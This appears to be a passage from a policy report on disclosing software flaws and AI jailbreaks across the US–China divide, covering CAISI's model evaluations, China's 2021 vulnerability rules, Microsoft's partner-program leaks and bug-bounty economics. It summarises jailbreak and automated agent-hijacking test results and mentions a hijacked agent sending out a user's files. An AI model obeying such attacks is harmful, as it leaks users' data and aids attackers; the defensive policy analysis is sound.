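| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with public jailbreaks, but never refused to work on exploits in ten test tasks |
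| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Did not prevent work on exploits or attacks |

There is no public evidence that CAISI told DeepSeek or Moonshot about these weaknesses before publishing. NIST's announcement about DeepSeek, the Kimi K3 assessment and the GLM-5.2 report do not mention notifying the developers. CAISI may have contacted them without saying so. It did not need their help to test GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it downloaded both models and ran them on its own servers. The GLM-5.2 report warns that the developer's hosted service might give different results, so Z.ai could not assume that every finding applied to its customers.

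Advance notice would have mattered most for Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July, which left the company at most four days to improve the safeguards or postpone the download release. Even a private warning on 17 July might have been too late for new safety training, but it would have given Moonshot more time to consider a delay.

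For the other models, the value of a private report depends on which attacks CAISI used. DeepSeek could have tested its models against common jailbreaks without help. But the GLM-5.2 evaluation also used an automated system that searched for new hijacking attacks suited to each model. Z.ai could not find those attacks in public sources, and its engineers could not work out what to fix from the published success rates.

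CERT/CC, which the US government sponsors, notified DeepSeek of the 2025 jailbreaks, so political hostility does not fully explain why there is no record of CAISI giving notice. CERT/CC works to get flaws fixed, whereas CAISI evaluates Chinese models to inform American officials and users, which it can do without contacting the developer. CAISI could still follow CERT/CC's practice and record in each evaluation when it notified the developer and what reply it received.

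## What happens to a report once a Chinese company has it?

A Chinese company that learns of a security flaw in its product must tell the government within two days, often before it has a fix. The government then shares the report among several agencies, and an office of China's main civilian intelligence service can access it. There is no public evidence that state hackers got a particular flaw from a company's report and used it in an attack. It is unclear whether the two-day rule covers jailbreaks, though a separate Chinese rule may require companies to report some of them.

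### What the 2021 rules require

Three Chinese agencies issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sets out the duties of product makers, network operators and people who find or publish flaws. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* lists the regulations' main articles.

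| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 4 | Nobody may illegally collect, sell or publish information about flaws |
| 5 | Companies must keep a channel open for reports and keep records for at least six months |
| 7 | A product's provider must check and fix a flaw promptly, report it to the industry ministry within two days, and tell affected users what to do |
| 9 | Finders may not publish a flaw before it is fixed, release tools for exploiting it, or give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's provider |
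| 10 | Platforms that collect flaws must register with the industry ministry |

The two-day reporting period begins when the provider detects or learns of the flaw, so an email from an American tester can start it. The tester has no duty to report to the ministry but cannot keep the flaw between themselves and the company. If the rules covered jailbreaks, DeepSeek would have had to report the two from CERT/CC by 8 March 2025, 48 days before the public heard of them.

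China can fine a provider 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000) if it refuses to comply or if its failure to comply has serious consequences. China has since amended the parent law (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026), but Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still describes the two-day report as current law. The guide assigns the duty to network operators, while Duan and Xie assign it to product providers. DeepSeek is arguably both, so it could not safely assume that the difference exempts it.

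Finders in China can put less pressure on a slow company than finders elsewhere, because they cannot set a deadline and publish when it passes. To publish before a fix exists, they must assess the risk jointly with the provider and report to the industry and police ministries, which control the release. If they publish after a fix exists, they must include the fix and may not exaggerate the danger. During major national events, publication also needs the police ministry's approval.

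The ban on telling foreigners about a vulnerability does not cover the product's provider. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, argued that the rule only blocks the trade in cyberweapons, since researchers can still warn foreign companies about flaws in their own products. Chinese researchers still give such warnings. 爱范儿's *顶级白帽跳槽智谱，用AI挖微软漏洞，微软还得说谢谢* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft had credited the Chinese researcher Yuki Chen for flaws found using a Z.ai model.

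The exception is less helpful when a flaw affects several companies. A researcher in Beijing could tell OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT, but asking CERT/CC to coordinate the case could break the rule, because CERT/CC does not provide ChatGPT. If the same flaw also affected DeepSeek, even a report to OpenAI would be legally awkward, because it would give a foreign company unpublished details of a weakness in a Chinese product.

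### Where the ministry sends a flaw

In *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced what happens next using the rules, official websites and membership lists. They describe three main government databases with confusingly similar names.

| Database | Who runs it | How it receives flaws |
|---|---|---|
| NVDB | The industry ministry | Compulsory reports from companies |
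| CNVD | CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team | Voluntary reports, partner platforms and the NVDB |
| CNNVD | The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency | Voluntary reports and quotas for partner companies |

The 2021 rules require the industry ministry to pass reports to CNCERT/CC and the police ministry. CNCERT/CC shares flaws with partner organisations, which are supposed to use the information to protect customers. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners include the Beijing office of the state security ministry's 13th Bureau; Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem; and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence.

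These connections are well documented, but the exact contents of each transfer are not. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can use the NVDB, and Cary and Del Rosso could not establish who may read full reports. An intelligence office on CNCERT/CC's partner list can receive information about flaws that companies had to report, but the list does not show how much technical detail the office gets or how soon.

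A report submitted through a Chinese bounty platform may also reach the same database. Vulbox, a marketplace where companies pay for reports, shares flaws with the CNVD. In November 2026, the NVDB signed a pact with 18 such platforms, including Vulbox, on how they collect, assess and publish flaws, according to 钛媒体's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026).

The state security ministry also gets flaws directly from partner companies. Its handbook requires a top-tier partner to employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that all 151 partners together must submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. Nobody outside the ministry can check how many they actually submit.

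### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains the software. The flaw became public on 9 December. China's industry ministry said it learned of the flaw that day from another organisation, 15 days after Apache did. Later that month, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its information-sharing platform. Alibaba Cloud replied that its engineer had followed normal industry practice, but that the company had not recognised how serious the flaw was and had failed to share the information in time.

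Article 9 allowed Alibaba to tell Apache. The ministry objected because Alibaba had not also told the ministry. It is debatable whether the written rules required that. Apache made Log4j, so Alibaba was an outsider, and Duan and Xie list outsiders' reports to the government as encouraged, not compulsory. But many companies build Log4j into their own products. If Alibaba did, it was also the provider of an affected product and had two days to report.

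Cary and Del Rosso took the case as a sign that researchers who find flaws in another company's code must report them to the ministry too, though they note that the rules do not expressly require this of independent researchers. The suspension does not settle the law, because it was not a fine or a court ruling. But it showed every Chinese technology company that the ministry expects to hear about serious flaws, including those in foreign software.

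AI has made that expectation matter much more. Z.ai's *披露账本*, a public ledger of flaws the company has recorded in software such as Linux and Apple's Safari, lists 2,436 flaws, 2,383 of them still undisclosed. Nearly half of all the flaws listed are rated high or critical. Some of the published ones have CNNVD numbers, but that doesn't show that the state security ministry knew of them early, since a database can number a flaw after it becomes public. Z.ai does not state on the ledger's front page whether it has given the government the unpublished ones.

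### Do state hackers use the reported flaws?

The most specific evidence is older than the 2021 rules. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that the state security ministry's database was slow to publish some of the most dangerous flaws. It concluded that the ministry was probably holding them back for its hackers. The ministry later removed its historical data from the website, as Cary and Del Rosso describe, which made an innocent explanation for the delays, such as extra checking, harder to believe. In 2018 Recorded Future also accused the ministry of altering the dates. The study is good evidence of how the ministry treated flaws it already had, but it cannot show what happens to the reports required since 2021.

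In its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, Microsoft reported that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the newer rules on compulsory reporting. Cary and Del Rosso cautioned that less than a year of data does not make a trend, yet in their conclusion they treat the increase as a sign that hackers are using flaws from the database. Their caution is more convincing, because the increase could also come from better detection or from hackers finding more flaws themselves, and Microsoft did not match any attack to an earlier company report.

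In leaked files from the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon, employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest (Insurance Journal, 2025). Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, a researcher who studied the files, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The employees' discussion suggests that they expected the ministry to have the flaws, but it does not show that i-Soon received any. Contest entries also reach the government differently from reports that a company receives by email.

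Some official American statements are more definite. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises Congress, states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. It also says researchers must submit every flaw they discover, which goes further than Duan and Xie's reading of the law. By contrast, Intrinsec's *China* (2024), from a French security company, described the regulation's impact as "relativised", or in need of qualification.

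Fast attacks are weak evidence of whether attackers use private reports. *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (Coker, 2026) reported that Chinese groups exploited a critical flaw called React2Shell within a day of its publication. Attackers who can work that quickly from public information need private reports less. Attacks that begin before publication would be stronger evidence. Recorded Future's *Charting China's Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) describes Chinese state groups exploiting zero-days widely, but those groups can also find zero-days themselves or buy them.

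Cary and Del Rosso argue that hacking organisations with access to the reports "would be negligent" not to use them. They are inferring this from incentives, but the inference is persuasive, and US agencies also exploit flaws they keep secret. A finder should assume that Chinese intelligence can read a report of an ordinary security bug. The importance of that access depends on how quickly the bug is fixed. Tencent aims to fix critical problems within 24 hours, so a flaw on its own servers might be gone before the ministry hears of it, but a flaw in software that people install stays useful to attackers until users update.

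### What the Chinese government says the rules are for

China presents the rules as a way to get flaws repaired. In its 2019 draft, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the industry ministry said it aimed for prompt patching and better protection. Parts of the final rules fit that account. Providers must fix flaws, warn their users and tell the makers of any faulty component, and the ban on early publication keeps details from criminals as well as foreigners.

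The ministry's database may also help defenders before a fix exists. If security companies can read the reports, they can write rules that detect attacks on undisclosed flaws. Cary and Del Rosso thought this would be an advantage over the American system, but could not confirm that the companies have this access.

Other evidence suggests that the system has been better at collecting flaws than at getting them fixed. The CNVD's section for industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power plants, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. At least one foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting its own flaws to the ministry but receiving no reports of flaws found by others. One company's experience is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the fall in published flaws.

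Patching seems to be slow too. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026) summarises an essay by the journalist Chang Che that compares how the United States and China responded to a serious flaw in PHP, a language behind most websites. A week after the flaw became public, the United States had patched over a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4%. This counts against the claim that central collection leads to quick repair, though it is not a test of the 2021 rules, because many things affect how fast website owners update.

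### Does a jailbreak count as a vulnerability?

The rules cover flaws in "network products", which include software. A chatbot is software, and a jailbreak defeats one of its protections, so a regulator could plausibly demand a report. But the published summaries of the rules do not mention models or jailbreaks, and the duties suit ordinary bugs better. For example, a provider must tell users about a fix, but the user who carries out a jailbreak is usually the attacker.

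Chinese companies seem to make the same distinction, judging by Tencent's bounty rules and DeepSeek's reply to CERT/CC. If jailbreaks counted as vulnerabilities, Article 5 would require Tencent to keep a channel open for reporting them. Tencent refuses such reports, which is some evidence that its lawyers think jailbreaks don't count, although a company's bounty terms do not bind the government.

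Agent hijacking would fit the rules much better. A hijacked agent that sends out a user's files has leaked private data, which is a standard security failure. A company that left this unreported because the model's behaviour caused it would be taking a considerable risk.

A jailbreak can also fall under a different law. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the relevant authorities. A foreign tester who sends DeepSeek examples of its public service explaining how to build a weapon may therefore trigger a government report even if the jailbreak does not count as a vulnerability. The measures require prompt action but set no two-day limit, and they do not direct these reports to the vulnerability platform.

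A Chinese intelligence agency would gain little from a report of a jailbreak that works only on a Chinese model, since it has easier ways to get help from a domestic model. A jailbreak that also works on a more capable American model would be more useful to it, which is another reason to warn the American developers first.

### China's new databases for AI flaws

China is building institutions that could determine what happens to these reports. In July 2026 a new alliance for governing AI security vulnerabilities set out to standardise how people find, report, handle, disclose and share them, according to ITBear's *启明星辰成人工智能安全漏洞治理联盟首批成员 共筑AI安全生态* (2026). The first companies to support a national AI security vulnerability database were announced at a security conference on 22 September. They include the security company Venustech (启明星辰, 2026).

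The database appears to belong to the state security ministry's system. 新浪财经's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026) reported that the CNNVD had chosen the security company 360 to help it find AI flaws, give early warning of them and report them. If the arrangement resembles the CNNVD's older partnerships, an intelligence agency will collect AI flaws from some of China's best security researchers.

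Neither announcement defines "AI vulnerability", which could mean bugs in the software that runs models, jailbreaks, or both. Neither mentions a duty for model developers to report. Finders may want to watch for the database's submission rules, because a category for jailbreaks would make Chinese companies much more likely to pass on the jailbreaks they receive.

Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that Chinese authorities are also developing a safety benchmark for large models, covering problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. A benchmark lets regulators find weak safeguards without waiting for an outsider's report. CAICT, the state institute that tests domestic models, is also one of four organisations that oversee the industry ministry's vulnerability platform, so it could easily combine its testing with the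 handling of vulnerability reports.

### The European Union's 24-hour rule

The EU, like China, now requires companies to report flaws to public authorities. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Policy Pulse* noted before the launch that companies would have to fill in the form by hand because the platform had no automatic connection.

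| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The provider learns of a flaw | The maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw |
| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours |
| Recipients | The industry ministry, then the police ministry and CNCERT/CC | A national response team and ENISA |
| Flaw that nobody has exploited | Compulsory report | No compulsory report |

The EU's deadline is shorter than China's, but it applies only to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Suppose an American tester privately reports an unexploited flaw in a program that a Chinese company sells in China and the EU. The company must tell Beijing within two days but need not tell the EU. If criminals later use the flaw, the company must send the EU an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

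European authorities therefore mostly hear about flaws that some attacker already knows about, which makes the reports less useful for new attacks. The reports are still sensitive because a fix may not exist yet, and the team that receives a report normally shares the warning with teams in other affected member states, though it can delay this on security grounds. While the EU was drafting the Act, security experts objected that governments could misuse such a collection for spying, a concern similar to the one about China's databases.

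The Act fits jailbreaks even less well. It mainly covers products that people install or connect to a network, so it may not cover a chatbot that runs entirely on its provider's website. The Act's definition of active exploitation also requires an attacker to act without the system owner's permission. Someone who jailbreaks an open-weight model on their own computer has that permission, so the jailbreak doesn't meet the definition even if the model gives dangerous answers.

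## How has sharing software flaws with vendors in rival countries changed?

American and Chinese companies still tell each other about software flaws, but Microsoft now gives its Chinese security partners less notice and less detail. It made the change in 2025 after three suspected leaks, only one of which it publicly traced to a named company. China has discouraged its researchers from showing flaws at foreign contests, and hackers used an exploit from a Chinese contest to spy on Uyghurs. AI companies can now find flaws in bulk, and they are choosing who gets their best tools first.

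### What Microsoft's partners receive

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers then race to exploit the flaws before everyone has updated. Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has told security companies about flaws in advance. An antivirus maker that hears about a flaw a day early can have its product blocking attacks by the time the fix comes out.

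Microsoft's program gives partners technical details, signs of attack such as malicious web addresses, and sometimes proof-of-concept code, which shows how to exploit a flaw. Defenders use the code to test their protections, but an attacker can adapt it. Microsoft excludes companies that sell attack tools, and it requires partners to sign a non-disclosure agreement and report on the protections they build. In July 2026 the program had four tiers.

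| Tier | Notice before the fix | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Partners that must report flaws under a law or policy |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners with no such duty |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced partners with no such duty |
| Validate | Not published | Invited partners with no such duty, who test Microsoft's guidance |

The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) counted 19 Chinese companies among roughly 100 partners. Twelve of them had also agreed to report flaws to the Ministry of State Security's database. China brings in less than 2% of Microsoft's revenue, but Microsoft has users there to protect. TechCentral reported in 2021 that if Microsoft excluded companies from unfriendly countries, it would also lose some of the intelligence on attacks that it gets from partners.

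### What Microsoft established about each leak

Only the 2012 leak has a named culprit. That March, proof-of-concept code for a flaw in every version of Windows leaked and reached a Chinese-language forum, as Burt reported in *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* (2012). According to SecurityWeek, the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team, which suggested that the leak came from someone in the vulnerability-sharing program. Microsoft concluded that Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese partner, had broken its non-disclosure agreement, and expelled the company. *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced the expulsion but gave no motive and did not accuse the Chinese government.

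In the 2021 case, security teams first saw attacks on Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, on 5 and 6 January. Microsoft told its top tier of partners about a critical flaw around 18 February. About ten days later, the attacks spread rapidly in a second wave, just before the fix came out on 2 March. The attacks compromised more than 60,000 email systems, and Microsoft blamed a Chinese state group it calls Hafnium. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that several security companies had found similarities between the tools used in the second wave and the proof-of-concept code Microsoft had sent to partners the week before.

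People familiar with Microsoft's inquiry said it focused on at least two Chinese companies, but Microsoft did not publicly accuse either. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Investigates Whether Leaked Proof of Concept* noted that the company also declined to say whether any Chinese partner had received the code. Microsoft has sometimes watermarked its material to trace leaks, but it is unclear whether it did so that February.

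A leak from the program cannot explain the January attacks, which began six weeks before Microsoft told those partners. It could explain the later surge, but the hackers may instead have guessed that a fix was coming and hurried to use the flaw first. Schneier (2021), in *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quoted an analysis by Nick Weaver that left both possibilities open. The similar tools are the best evidence of a leak, though people who attack the same flaw may independently write similar code.

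The evidence from 2025 is also circumstantial. In May, a Vietnamese researcher won $100,000 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, for demonstrating a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management software. Chinese hackers began attacking on 7 July, the day before Microsoft planned to release a fix. The campaign breached more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

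Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, thought "the likeliest scenario" was that someone in MAPP had used its information to build the attack. He said Microsoft had notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Babu's *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*. Those dates are 14 days, five days and one day before the planned fix, which suggests that Microsoft notified each tier separately.

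If so, a partner in the lowest tier learned of the flaw on the day the attacks began, which left hackers very little time to build anything from a leak. Partners in higher tiers had much longer. The public record does not show which tiers the Chinese companies were in, so it is hard to judge whether one of them could have been the source.

The attacks have other possible explanations. Anyone who followed Pwn2Own had known since May that SharePoint had a serious flaw, and skilled hackers could have looked for it themselves. Microsoft's first fix was also incomplete, which may explain some of the later breaches but not the attacks before the fix. In August Microsoft still had "multiple working theories on the cause". Beijing denied involvement, Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*.

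### The 2025 restriction

In July 2025, without publicly identifying a leaker, Microsoft cut back what the program sends to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. It confirmed the change in August. Claims Journal reported that these partners would no longer receive proof-of-concept code and would instead get "a more general written description" at the same time as the fix. Chinese partners had previously had at least 24 hours' notice. The 2026 rules allow them six hours' notice.

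The restriction depends on a partner's legal duties rather than its nationality, but it was clearly a response to China, where the 2021 regulations set a two-day deadline for reporting flaws. That deadline alone would have forced only Chinese partners with more than two days' notice to report a flaw before Microsoft fixed it. A partner with 24 hours' notice could wait until the day after the fix and still report on time. It is also debatable whether the duty covers flaws in another company's product.

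Informal pressure is probably the greater risk, particularly for the 12 partners with agreements to supply the state security ministry's database. Dakota Cary, who traced how Chinese agencies share reported flaws, called the restriction a "fantastic change" and said the Chinese members had to respond to their government's incentives. A hacker who obtained the new notices would have six hours and no code to copy. But the restriction also gives Chinese security companies less time to protect Microsoft's customers.

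In June 2026 Microsoft still listed at least ten Chinese companies as partners in the program, including Alibaba and Baidu. It had removed Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020 because of American export controls, not leaks. Microsoft also confirmed in 2025 that it had closed the centres, unvisited since 2019, where Chinese officials could inspect its source code for backdoors.

### Meltdown and Spectre

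MAPP partners get early notice of flaws so that they can defend Microsoft's products, while other Chinese companies need it because the flaw is in their own products. In June 2017 a Google researcher found Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in nearly every computer chip of recent decades that let malicious programs read sensitive data from memory. Google extended its usual 90-day embargo to 9 January 2018 because the repairs were complex, but the news leaked and the companies disclosed the flaws on 3 January.

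By then Intel had warned a small group of customers, reportedly including China's Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government. Homeland Security staff learned of the flaws from the news, according to Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, and a White House official said the NSA had not known either. Intel said it had planned to tell the government before 9 January, but the news broke first. Some smaller American cloud companies got no warning and were still working on fixes weeks later.

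Security researchers found no evidence that anyone had misused the information about the flaws. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, thought it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew about them, because it monitors such communications. Alibaba called any suggestion that it had shared the information with the government "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo cited its non-disclosure agreement. Lenovo used the warning as intended, publishing advice for customers on the day the flaws became public.

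China had not yet issued its 2021 regulations. Under them, a Chinese computer maker that received the same warning today would have to report it to the government within two days, even if the embargo had six months left.

Congress mainly wanted to know why companies had told the US government about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws so late. In January 2018, a House committee asked seven companies who had proposed the embargo on disclosing the flaws, how it had affected critical infrastructure, and when they had told CERT/CC and the government's own emergency response team. None had told either body before the flaws became public, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Senators then wrote to 12 companies, and only IBM reported contacting the government beforehand, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre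 Secrecy*.

Intel declined to testify at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that July. The chairman, John Thune, said the committee had confirmed that Huawei also knew about the flaws early. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted ways to make the government's equipment suppliers notify Homeland Security promptly, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*.

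Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (2018) reported that Art Manion of CERT/CC told senators it was difficult to avoid notifying foreign organisations and almost impossible to control their communication with their governments. Thune and his House counterpart also wrote to CERT/CC about the danger of late notice to companies that must test fixes before installing them. The lawmakers were mostly asking companies to warn more people sooner, starting with the US government, rather than to exclude Chinese companies whose products needed repair.

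### Hacking contests and the Tianfu Cup

Chinese researchers used to bring many of their discoveries to foreign contests such as Pwn2Own, which pass flaws on to the vendors. They had dominated these contests for years, but in 2018 they stayed away from Pwn2Own in Vancouver. Yang reported in *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don’t help others* that the government had told Chaitin, a Beijing company, not to take part in such events. The contest's director blamed the researchers' absence on "regulatory changes in some countries", according to CyberScoop's *China’s government is keeping its security researchers from attending conferences*.

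China's published rule was narrower than a ban. A 2018 notice, available in English as CSET's *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions*, required people involved in major government or military projects to get police approval before entering overseas contests. Contestants also had to tell police about any flaws they found that affected national security or stability. The message to Chaitin suggests officials gave broader instructions in private.

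The founder of Qihoo 360 had argued that researchers and their knowledge should "stay in China" to preserve the strategic value of zero-days, according to Threatpost. In November 2018 the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese contest, offered more than $1 million in prizes. Qihoo 360 researcher Qixun Zhao won the top prize of $200,000 for a chain of exploits that took control of the newest iPhones, according to Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs*.

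Hackers then used the exploit against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Apple confirmed that the attacks lasted about two months. Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits* (2021) noted that this period ran from just after the contest until Apple released its fix. US officials also linked the attacks to the contest. Zhao denied involvement and said he could not remember who had received the code. He also suggested that the attackers had probably used it after the fix, but Google's and Apple's evidence contradicts this.

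The link between the contest and the attacks is strong, but no public evidence shows who gave the exploit to the hackers. The attacks came more than two years before the 2021 regulations, so Chinese hackers were able to obtain a researcher's discovery without a compulsory reporting law.

### Who hears first about flaws that AI finds

A company can now share the AI model that finds flaws, as well as warnings about the flaws. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing. *Policy Pulse* names 11 of the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview, none of them Chinese: Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. *Policy Pulse* does not name about 40 others, but they are unlikely to include a Chinese company because Anthropic does not offer its services in mainland China.

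Ireland's national cybersecurity centre called the limited release responsible, while the publication ProMarket questioned whether it broke American competition law. Chinese companies cannot use the model to search their own products, but they can install the fixes that Glasswing produces for Linux and other open-source software.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets no limit by country, so a Chinese open-source maintainer should receive the same report as an American one, with a suggested fix where possible. If the maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It generally waits 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details.

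Anthropic's policy covers closed-source software only where the company has permission to test it, which probably excludes most Chinese commercial products. Its new deadlines of 30 and 45 days will apply to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Until then, the 90-day deadline applies.

Z.ai opened its disclosure site in August 2026, the day it announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find flaws. It gave selected security partners access first and planned to strengthen the safeguards for two weeks before releasing the parameters, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. After that, defenders and attackers in any country could download the model, so Z.ai's partners had a much shorter head start than Glasswing's partners. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

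Z.ai's site lists flaws in the Linux kernel, Apache projects and products from VMware, which belongs to Broadcom, a Glasswing partner. It is not clear how many of the affected vendors Z.ai has told. Some could be working on fixes under an embargo.

Individual reports cross the border in both directions, as Yuki Chen's reports to Microsoft and Tencent's repair of HunyuanDiT show. But the totals that Anthropic and Z.ai have announced do not show how common such reports are, because they do not separate domestic vendors from foreign ones.

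### Which recipients get less

Sharing has fallen most with security companies that defend other vendors' products. Microsoft now gives its Chinese partners six hours' notice of flaws instead of at least a day's, and no longer sends them attack code. Reports to the maker of a flawed product have changed less. China's regulations still let researchers warn a foreign vendor about its own product, and Anthropic's policy treats maintainers in all countries alike. These cases involve only a few companies, and others may have cut back further or not at all.

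A Chinese AI developer that receives a report of a jailbreak in its own model is the product's maker and needs the details to fix the flaw. Microsoft's restriction is therefore a poor reason to send DeepSeek a vague report. It applies better to warning other companies that run copies of DeepSeek's models, since they could tighten their monitoring without receiving a working jailbreak.

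## What do bug bounties show about why finders report or sell?

Most people who report software flaws earn little from it, and higher rewards bring in only slightly more reports. The few experts who find the most serious flaws seem to care much more about price. OpenAI now pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, but its secrecy terms may stop the finder from telling another developer. There is no public evidence that any Chinese developer pays foreigners for jailbreaks, so an American who reports one to a Chinese developer will probably not be paid.

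### What a finder can gain

Someone who finds a flaw can report it for a bounty, sell it to a broker or a government, publish it for the credit, or do nothing. Reporting it is worth about *qB* + *C* − *T*, where *B* is the reward, *q* is the chance of getting it, *C* is the value the finder puts on credit and on helping the public, and *T* is the trouble of writing the report and dealing with the company. Selling it is worth *S* − *R*, where *S* is the price and *R* is the legal risk plus any guilt. Doing nothing is worth zero, so finders stay silent when every other option is worth less than zero to them.

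Suppose a company offers $50,000 and the finder has a 20% chance of getting it. The reward is then worth $10,000 on average. A broker's guaranteed $15,000 is the better offer unless the finder values credit and a clear conscience at more than $5,000.

Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Sridhar and Ng (2021) point out in *Hacking for good* that slow repairs therefore discourage finders, because more of them waste time on flaws that someone else has already reported. Fear of lawsuits also discourages reporting. They cite a survey of 1,698 leading finders on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, in which nearly 25% had kept a flaw to themselves because the affected company had no policy protecting people who report flaws.

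### What the same flaw sells for

The best-known prices are for exploits that take over an iPhone remotely. Apple buys them to fix its phones, while brokers buy them to resell, mostly to governments.

| Date | Buyer | Highest advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Zerodium, an American broker | $2 million |
| August 2019 | Apple | $1 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero, a Russian broker | $20 million |
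| April 2024 | Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates | $5 million to $7 million |
| October 2025 | Apple | $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses |

The offers have different conditions, and actual payments may be much lower. Governments rarely publish what they pay, so brokers' lists are the best available guide. Brokers often pay in instalments that stop if the maker fixes the flaw, which gives the seller a continuing reason to keep quiet.

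Most flaws are worth far less. The median bounty in Sridhar and Ng's data, which end in January 2020, was about $370. Few people who find such flaws have a real choice between a bounty and a government contract.

Researchers from MIT and Harvard worked with HackerOne to model the zero-day market. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* reports their conclusion that price alone does not control this market, and that paying for better flaw-finding tools reduces attackers' stockpiles more efficiently. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty and worked on the study, told eWeek that bounties would remove many of the basic flaws criminals use but leave well-funded intelligence programmes unaffected. The people who supply those programmes tend to rely on deep knowledge of one target, so they may not be the ones who take part in bounties.

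### How finders respond to money

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards, an average of about $1,160 each, while Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190, an average of about $3,000. Google paid between $500 and $10,000 per reward and Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*. The chance of a large payment may have helped Google get more reports for about the same money, though the two browsers also had different flaws to find.

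Bounty hunters found 28% of the flaws that Google fixed and announced in Chrome, and 24% of those in Firefox. Both bounty programs cost less than hiring full-time researchers would have. But most finders who earned a reward earned only one, and the work seldom paid as much as a full-time job.

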